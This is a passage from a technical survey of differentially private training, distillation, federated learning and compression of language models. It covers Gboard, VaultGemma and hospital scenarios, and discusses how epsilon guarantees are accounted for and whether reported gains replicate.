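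The second American model has a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than the first because it trained for fewer rounds and used a six-day timer instead of a two-day one, so a phone could join at most twice instead of seven times. Secure aggregation does not itself lower $\varepsilon$, and Xu and colleagues found it notably slower. Of the more than twenty models they report, only the American and Spanish ones have versions that used it.

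Gboard also uses private models to re-rank the candidate words as someone types. The models for seven European languages had $\varepsilon$ between 5.13 and 9.56. With them, users changed 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words and typed 0.3% to 0.8% more words per minute. None of the guarantees accounts for the privacy loss from what Xu and colleagues call a modest amount of tuning.

### Distilling a public model before private training

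A large model trained only on public text can teach the small one before private training starts, and this teaching uses none of the privacy budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, using a simulation that treated each user's posts on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, as the text on one phone. The teacher was LaMDA, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, and the students had fewer than 10 million.

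The researchers ran LaMDA on public web text and stored its scores for the ten most likely next tokens at each position. They trained the student on the text and these scores, then ran 1,600 rounds of private training on users' posts. The table shows how often an LSTM, an older type of neural network that Gboard also uses, predicted the next token correctly.

| Public training | Share of the public text used | $\varepsilon=1.77$ | $\varepsilon=18.71$ |
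|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.7% | 28.9% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 100% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| Distillation from LaMDA | 1% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Distillation on selected text | 0.08% | 28.0% | 30.6% |

Ordinary pretraining without a teacher achieved nearly all of the gain of more than 7 points that Wang and colleagues credit to distillation at $\varepsilon=1.77$. Distillation added 0.7 points over ordinary pretraining, but on a small transformer it was 0.3 points worse. Using the large model cut public training time on one graphics card from a week to about a day.

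### Choosing public text that resembles users' text

The last row of the table uses a different method. The small model trains privately for 800 rounds, and the server then scores every public text $x$ by

$$\log p_{\text{priv}}(x)+\log p_{\text{pub}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{priv}}$ is the probability that the privately trained small model gives the text and $p_{\text{pub}}$ is LaMDA's. The small model trains on the best-scoring 0.08% with LaMDA's help, then returns to the phones for the remaining 800 rounds. Choosing the texts is post-processing, so it uses no extra budget.

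Both scores contain errors, the small model's because noise was added during its training on users' text, and LaMDA's because it was trained on different text. If these errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging the two scores halves the squared error. In the tests, LaMDA's score helped a little at $\varepsilon=1.77$ (28.0% against 27.8% for the LSTM). At $\varepsilon=18.71$, where the small model's score is less noisy, LaMDA's score made almost no difference to the LSTM and slightly hurt the transformer.

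This method reduced public training to a few hours and was about as accurate as using all the text. But it interrupts private training halfway through, which is awkward in a system that runs on millions of phones.

### Writing text for pretraining

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, left the training process alone and changed only the public text. They used PaLM 2-S, another Google language model, in three ways:

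- It read 782 gigabytes of web text and kept the 136 gigabytes on topics that people might discuss on their phones.
- It wrote 19 gigabytes of chats between invented people. The prompts varied the sender's age and gender, the app, the day and the time, and the model itself proposed whom to message and about what.
- It rewrote some of the filtered web pages as chats, which added 10 gigabytes.

The invented chats alone contained only 79% of the words in the keyboard's vocabulary, and a model learns nothing in pretraining about a word it never sees. The rewritten pages contained 99% of the vocabulary.

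Before private training, a model of about 6 million parameters pretrained on all three kinds of text predicted the next word on real users' phones more accurately than a baseline pretrained on the original web text. The relative gain was 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India. The lead seems to have shrunk during private training, because Wu and colleagues describe the accuracy then as better than or comparable to the baseline's. The final model beat the baseline in a live test at the same privacy setting.

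Most of the gain may come from the filter, since the filtered web pages alone gave a better model than all the chats.

The prompts were based on common sense about what people type. *POPri* (2025) points out that nobody had refined them using clients' actual data, which could make the text less relevant. Its method collects private feedback from clients on synthetic samples and uses that feedback to tune the large model that generates them.

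Google has also used a private small model to improve data for a large one. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), a large model writes pairs of mistyped and corrected sentences, and a second model gives more weight to pairs that resemble what people type on phones. The second model learns these weights by predicting the results of a few live tests, partly from scores by a small private model that runs on phones. The small model's differential privacy guarantee covers its scores but not the live test results, which are collected from users separately. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that this combination of synthetic text and federated learning can improve both small and large models in Gboard.

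### FedPromo and EFFEKT

In Google's work, the small model is the product, and the large model helps before or between rounds of private training. FedPromo reverses these roles for image recognition. Clients train a small proxy model so that a large model on the server can learn from their data without accessing it. In *EFFEKT*, Caligiuri, Barbato and colleagues (2026) describe FedPromo and their successor to it.

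In FedPromo, the server distils DINOv2, a large image model, into a proxy of about 2.5 million parameters that produces similar features for the same image. The distillation uses public images related to the clients' data, for example a public set of car images when the clients hold a different set. Each client then trains only the head, the last layer, which turns features into classes. The server averages the heads and attaches the result to DINOv2, which works because the two models' features are similar.

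EFFEKT adds two steps on the server in each round. It first keeps the clients' heads separate and trains a small adapter for DINOv2 until DINOv2's predictions through each head agree with the proxy's on public images. It then averages the heads and retrains both models slightly so that their features match again.

The tests divided CompCars, a set of car photographs, among 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 500 rounds. To protect privacy, each client clips what it sends and adds noise to it. The table shows accuracy at $\delta=10^{-5}$.

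| $\varepsilon$ | FedPromo | EFFEKT |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 35.8% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 35.6% |
| 2.5 | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 14.2% | 15.1% |

EFFEKT was better throughout, but its lead fell from 7.2 points without noise to 0.9 at $\varepsilon=1$. Its extra steps learn from each client's head separately, so they may depend more on details that the noise destroys.

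The stated $\varepsilon$ overstates the protection against the server. Caligiuri and colleagues lower it to account for the random choice of ten clients in each round, but this is valid only against someone who doesn't know which clients took part, and the server chose them. For a client that takes part in about 50 of the 500 rounds, $\varepsilon$ against the server would be in the thirties rather than the 10 listed in the table.

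The accuracies were also measured on DINOv2 with the clients' head attached, so they don't show how well the proxy would work on a phone. And the method depends on suitable public images. When the server used ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, instead of images of other cars, EFFEKT's accuracy without noise fell from 43.0% to 2.9%.

### When the clients are institutions

Hiding a whole client is far harder when ten hospitals train a model together than when thousands of phones do. With $z=7$, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation of $0.001\,C$ per weight for 6,500 phones and $0.7\,C$ for ten hospitals. Groups of institutions therefore usually protect single records instead. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) distinguishes protecting clients from protecting records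 and aims mainly to protect records, with a server that everyone trusts to add the noise.

Tran and colleagues also correct an error in the usual way of sharing LoRA matrices. LoRA represents a change to the weights as a product $BA$, and servers often average the $B$s and the $A$s separately. If one hospital has $B=A=1$ and another has $B=A=3$, the average change is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. Noise makes the mismatch worse. They instead average the products, then split the result into two small matrices again, adding the noise during the split.

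*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) needs only one round of communication and no training at the hospitals. Each hospital uses a public model to turn its images into short lists of numbers, clips the lists, and adds them up for each diagnosis. It also adds up products of these numbers, which show how they vary together. The server receives only the totals over all hospitals, adds noise, and generates synthetic images from the noisy totals. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, it can then train students of any size on those images with no further privacy loss.

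The noise is the same for every diagnosis, so it distorts the average of 25 images 200 times as much as the average of 5,000. The guarantee also treats diagnoses as public, and the method releases their exact counts, which leaves the same privacy gap for rare diseases that the control codes leave in DistilDP. Hoefler and colleagues describe a way to protect the diagnoses too, but it is not part of the main method.

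### Encryption and differential privacy

Encryption protects only the messages, so a released model can still reveal information about the hospitals that trained it. Suppose ten hospitals average their updates under encryption and release the model. Nine of them could work together to get the average from the released model, subtract their own contributions and recover the tenth hospital's update without breaking the encryption. Adding noise to the average would limit what they could learn.

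Kanpak and colleagues' HE-OFT avoids this by never releasing the shared part of the model. Each client trains an adapter and a head on a public model, keeps the adapter and uploads the encrypted change to its head once. The server combines the heads using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. To classify a text, a client sends encrypted features and receives only the predicted label. On five tasks with ten clients, HE-OFT was 61% to 79% accurate, compared with 20% to 48% for a client training alone. Its accuracy was 85% to 96% of that of a version that released its model.

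A membership inference attack shows how much that release would weaken privacy. On CIFAR-100, the attack on the released version had an AUC of 0.690 and identified 7.2% to 8.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Kanpak and colleagues also attacked what HE-OFT itself exposes on three text tasks, where the AUC stayed between 0.47 and 0.53.

Those low values are measurements, and a better attack could raise them. The security proof shows that the labels reveal no more about a record than the decrypted shared head would, but it does not limit how much the decrypted head would reveal. The proof also assumes more masking noise during decryption than the tested version used. Kanpak and colleagues calculate that a client working with the server could recover the secret key by repeating one query about 500,000 times. They recommend blocking repeated queries and using more masking noise.

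They are less favourable to differential privacy than the definition justifies. They bound an attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, by $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which says nothing once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.69. Applying the definition in both directions, and ignoring $\delta$, gives a tighter bound:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

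At $\varepsilon=1$ this is 46 percentage points. Kanpak and colleagues report that FedAUXfdp, which also exchanges updates once but protects them with noise, lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same $\varepsilon$.

HE-OFT is also too slow for a keyboard. One query takes 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, or an estimated 1 to 4 minutes with a graphics card. In the tested version, all ten clients had to help decrypt each answer.

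## How accuracy depends on the privacy budget

Google's keyboard models lost little accuracy to noise because each training round spread the noise over thousands of phones. A hospital with 50,000 notes has to spread it over far less data. The accuracy the hospital loses depends on $\varepsilon$, but also on the number of notes it has, the number it uses in each step, the number of steps and the number of weights it trains.

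### How long the noise is

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, give the basic arithmetic. With noise scale $\sigma$, clipping threshold $C$, batch size $B$ and $p$ trained weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{p}}{B}$$

With clipping norm $C=1$, noise multiplier $\sigma=1$ and batch size $B=4{,}096$, the noise has a length of about 2.2 for DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, and 6.8 for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, so the noise in each step is at least about twice as long as the signal for DistilGPT-2 and nearly seven times as long for GPT-2 Large.

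The hospital can't choose $\sigma$ freely, because the privacy budget, the number of notes $N$ and the number of steps $T$ determine it. If every step uses all the notes, the privacy loss is $\mu=\sqrt T/\sigma$, and the length of the noise becomes

$$\frac{C\sqrt{T\,p}}{N\mu}$$

Smaller random batches take less compute, but they can't reduce the noise below this level for the same $T$. The table starts from one case, with $C=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, and changes one quantity at a time.

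| Setting | Length of the noise |
|---|---|
| 82 million weights, 50,000 notes, 100 steps, $\varepsilon=8$ | 1.1 |
| The same with $\varepsilon=1$ | 6.8 |
| The same with 500,000 notes | 0.11 |
| The same with 400 steps | 2.2 |
| The same with 774 million weights | 3.3 |
| The same with 2.9 million weights (LoRA) | 0.2 |

Using ten times as many notes reduces the noise tenfold, a larger reduction than the hospital would get by loosening $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 8. Taking four times as many steps doubles the noise in each step, but it can still help because noise partly cancels over many steps.

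Large batches help if the hospital can run them. In the 2021 experiments, with the number of steps fixed, a larger batch almost always gave a better model at the same $\varepsilon$. The gain fades beyond a batch size of roughly $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$, according to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Taken at face value, this formula gives about 14,000 notes per step for the first row of the table.

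### Why larger pretrained models still do better

In the 2021 experiments, small models did not beat large ones, and training a few weights did not beat training all of them, although both should have happened by this arithmetic. At $\varepsilon=3$, RoBERTa-large reached 86.4% on MNLI and RoBERTa-base reached 82.5%. The researchers tuned their settings on the smallest model of each family and reused them for the larger ones, which if anything favoured the small models.

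The number of trained weights was also a poor predictor of accuracy. One task was to describe restaurants from tables of facts, scored by BLEU (overlap with a reference text, from 0 to 100). At $\varepsilon=8$, training all 125 million weights of GPT-2 scored 63.2. LoRA scored 63.4 with about 0.15 million trained weights, which would make the noise vector about 29 times shorter at the same settings. Training only the top two layers scored 26.9, and training the whole model from random weights scored 24.2.

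*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for how private learning can work in high dimensions. A gradient may have millions of coordinates and still point mostly along a few directions. Noise in the other directions does little harm because the loss hardly changes along them. With $\sigma=1$ and $B=4{,}096$, the noise within any 100 directions has a length of about 0.0024.

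They proved a version of this for convex losses, which have a single valley. Let $G_k$ bound the length of the gradient that remains after removing the best $k$ directions. If $G_k\le G_0k^{-c}$ for some $c>1/2$, the expected gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss is at most a constant times

$$G_0D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon N}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights does not appear. A good starting point shortens $D$, which agrees with the finding that a student's starting weights mattered more than its soft labels.

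Because neural networks don't have convex losses, the researchers also ran a test on DistilRoBERTa, a student of a larger public model. They trained about 7 million of its weights to classify film reviews at $\varepsilon=8$ and recorded 2,000 gradients during training. They then trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 100 directions but still adding noise to all 7 million weights. Accuracy was again about 90%, compared with 92% without noise. They found the top 100 directions from the recorded gradients, which had no noise added, so this is a diagnostic test and not a private training method. It covers one model and one task, and they do not regard it as a complete validation of the theory.

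For distillation, this means that a large teacher doesn't necessarily lose more accuracy than a small one when it trains with noise, so DistilDP can reasonably use a large teacher. Having fewer weights is also not in itself a reason to expect a small student to lose less accuracy from noise.

### Training from scratch

Small models have the advantage when there are no public weights to start from. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio $\sigma/B$ of the noise multiplier to the batch size. For any privacy budget, number of records and amount of computing, they could then list the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that fit these limits and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

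With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model had about $10^8$ parameters, compared with about $10^{10}$ under the usual rules for training without noise. Those rules use 20 tokens of text per parameter. For private training with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

Even at $\varepsilon=1{,}000$, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter behaved more as it did at $\varepsilon=1$ than as it did without noise.

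Increasing the privacy budget, the data and the computation together works best. With 100 million records and $\varepsilon=1$, the loss improved little beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, where the best configuration used a model with 114 million parameters. Although more computation allows larger batches, they can't reduce the noise below a floor set by the dataset size $N$, the number of training steps $T$ and $\varepsilon$. By one estimate, training a billion-parameter model well would take records from a billion people, $\varepsilon\approx10$ and about $10^{23}$ operations.

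These predictions rest on training runs with batches of 1,024. The researchers inferred the effect of larger batches from the noise ratio alone, which they note may understate the benefit.

### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to plan VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with noise from the first step. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise multiplier was 0.614 and the average batch held 517,989 sequences, so the noise had a length of only about 0.04, compared with at most 1 for the gradient.

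The drawback was the amount of computation. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, which is roughly four passes over the data, or 53,000 tokens per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the loss predicted from the scaling laws.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a passage, SIQA contains questions about social situations, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

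| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no noise | GPT-2 1.5B, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In the blog post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate that it lags non-private models by roughly five years, since it performs about as well as GPT-2. The noise added for privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Google built VaultGemma with the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

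The gap on TriviaQA fits the purpose of the privacy guarantee. Sinha and McKenna explain that a fact that occurs in only one training sequence has essentially no effect on VaultGemma's answers, but the model can learn one that occurs in many. When they prompted it with the first 50 tokens of training texts, they detected no case of it producing the next 50. Every Gemma version trained without noise showed some memorisation in the same test.

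The guarantee weakens for repeated text. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the simple bound is $\varepsilon=14$. When data is clearly linked to individual users, Sinha and McKenna recommend making the user the unit of protection.

No larger open model trained entirely with differential privacy appears to have followed VaultGemma. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as proof that the method works at production scale, then discussed private fine-tuning of Gemma models.

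### Separating the cost of compression from the cost of privacy

A small private model can perform worse than a large non-private one because of its size, the noise, or both. Separating these effects requires testing a large and a small model, each with and without noise. The 2022 BERT tests lacked the small model without noise. The 2021 experiments on chat replies included all four models, but GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium were trained separately, so the smaller was not compressed from the larger. The table shows perplexity.

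| Model | No noise | $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.52 | 24.59 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15.40 | 20.68 |

Noise multiplied perplexity by 1.33 for the smaller model and 1.34 for the larger one. The smaller model's perplexity was about 1.2 times the larger model's with or without noise, so the larger model's advantage here did not come from greater robustness to noise.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, distillation and quantization on current models without added noise, so its results show the effect of compression alone. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed model kept. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice questions, and the reasoning tests are mostly mathematics and science problems that take several steps.

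| Model | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| | Half pruned, then distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
| | 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 90.4 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| | 43% smaller, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 91.9 | 57.3 | 91.1 |
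| | 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 99.0 | 95.4 | 100.0 |

Von Rad and colleagues found that compression preserved knowledge far better than reasoning. PPC-GPT's science questions include ARC, which they count as knowledge, so its results probably understate how much pruning hurts harder tasks. In their experiments, calibrating pruning on reasoning problems instead of web pages raised a half-pruned LLaMA's score on school mathematics problems from 36.9% to 55%. The calibration problems came from public collections, so a hospital could do the same without using any of its privacy budget.

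None of the private methods described so far uses quantization, although it seems to need the least compute. Storing LLaMA-3.1 8B in 4-bit weights cut the file from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes and took about 17 minutes. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that the distilled versions take at least 120 hours to produce on a cluster with 20,480 gigabytes of graphics memory. A hospital that has trained a model with DP-SGD can quantize it using public calibration text and keep the same privacy guarantee, because this is post-processing. If a 5.4-gigabyte model fits on its machine, the hospital may not need a student model.

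Von Rad and colleagues also scored "privacy", meaning how a model handles requests for sensitive information and whether it discloses any when prompted. The two distilled LLaMA models kept only 62% and 70% of the original score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the privacy score did not correlate significantly with how much ability a model kept. The score does not test membership inference or give a value of $\varepsilon$.

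### Why ε values from different papers cannot be ranked

The methods in this field differ in what they protect and from whom. The table compares them for a hospital that works with a company's server.

| Method | What $\varepsilon$ covers | Outsider with the small model | Company's server | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE | One record, or one person if all their records are in one shard | Protected | Sees the records if it runs the training | Public inputs, and the $\varepsilon$ value itself when it depends on the votes |
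| DPKD and DPIMP | One example | Protected | Sees the records if it runs the training | A patient's other notes |
| DistilDP | One example | Protected, except for the control codes | Sees the records if it runs the training | The mix of control codes |
| DP-OPD | One example | Protected if the teacher never saw the records | Sees the records if it runs the training | The teacher's own training data |
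| FDKT | One record | Not protected after noise-free retraining | Protected | Facts that many records share |
| FedCoT and PPC-GPT | One token | Not protected after noise-free retraining | Protected one token at a time | The meaning of the whole text |
| Gboard | One device | Protected | With secure aggregation, sees only the exact sum of updates | Privacy lost in tuning |

PPC-GPT's accuracy barely changed between $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=10$, but those budgets apply to single tokens, so its results cannot be compared with DPKD's at $\varepsilon=4$.

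Two methods with the same privacy unit may still use different values of $\delta$. For example, a single noisy release with $\varepsilon=4$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ has $\varepsilon\approx6$ at $\delta=10^{-10}$, the value used for the Gboard figures. A paper that uses a larger $\delta$ can therefore report a smaller $\varepsilon$ without providing stronger privacy.

The reported $\varepsilon$ also depends on the accounting method. For one set of runs on MNLI, the 2021 paper gives $\varepsilon=3$ by one method, 2.75 by a tighter one and 2.52 by an approximation that is not a strict upper bound. For SST-2, the same three methods give 3, 2.41 and 1.73. The perplexity table for GPT-2 students combines runs on different amounts of data, even though every private student in it has $\varepsilon=2$ per example.

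### Tuning and public pretraining

Few papers count the privacy budget used to choose their settings. In the 2021 experiments, badly chosen settings left a privately trained model close to its random starting point, while good ones brought it near the best published results. A hospital would have to try several settings, and each trial on its notes uses some of the budget. If it ran ten trials at $\varepsilon=2$ each and treated all ten as released, the total would be about $\varepsilon=7.5$ by the formula for Gaussian noise. Better accounting exists for releasing only the best run, but the hospital would have to apply it. The 2021 researchers tuned on one public task and reused the settings elsewhere, which uses no privacy budget for tuning if the settings transfer.

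When a model is pretrained on public data, its reported $\varepsilon$ can understate the total privacy loss. Bao and Bindschaedler's *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* lists published results on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy without outside data was 82.5% at $\varepsilon=8$, while another method reached 96.7% at $\varepsilon=1$ after pretraining on ImageNet. Much of the second method's accuracy came from the ImageNet images, which its $\varepsilon$ doesn't cover.

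Whether it matters that the pretraining data have no privacy guarantee depends on whose data they are. Bao and Bindschaedler observe that pretraining data help most when they resemble the private data, which is also when it is hardest to believe that they are harmless. A model pretrained on patients' posts in a health forum would be a good starting point for a hospital, but the people who wrote the posts would have no guarantee. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security". Starting from VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy, would avoid the problem, but it is a much weaker model.

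### How well reported gains hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler also repeated the experiments behind 11 recent techniques for private training, all on image classification. They reproduced the results of all 11 in the original settings, but only 7 gave the full improvement claimed for them on other datasets or network designs. Some of the papers behind the other 4 reported a single run, tested a narrow set of tasks or never checked which part of the method produced the gain.

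One lucky run can look like a new record, especially in private training, where the noise adds another source of chance. Repeating runs would help, but DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long per pass over the data as ordinary training. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend a paired t-test, which compares the average gain with how much it varies between runs, together with a measure of effect size.

Suppose a new method beats the old one by 1.0, 0.2 and 1.5 points in three paired runs. The average gain is 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 0.66, so $t=0.9/(0.66/\sqrt3)\approx2.4$. The usual 5% threshold for three runs is 4.3, so the gain could still be due to chance. With the same average and standard deviation over ten runs, $t$ would be 4.3, well above the threshold of 2.3, and the evidence for a gain would be convincing.

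A faulty baseline can make a method look better than it is, even if the runs are repeated many times. One method that adds noise to compressed gradients seemed far better than ordinary private fine-tuning, but researchers in 2021 traced the weak results for ordinary fine-tuning to a bug in the code. With the bug fixed, that code gave results on SST-2 similar to their own. Their version of ordinary fine-tuning, which turns each classification task into filling in a missing word, also beat the newer method at $\varepsilon=8$ on all four language tasks when both used RoBERTa-large.

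Nobody seems to have run a similar replication study on private distillation or pruning of language models. Many of the reported gains are small enough to need replication. For example, DPKD's soft labels added at most 0.3 points.
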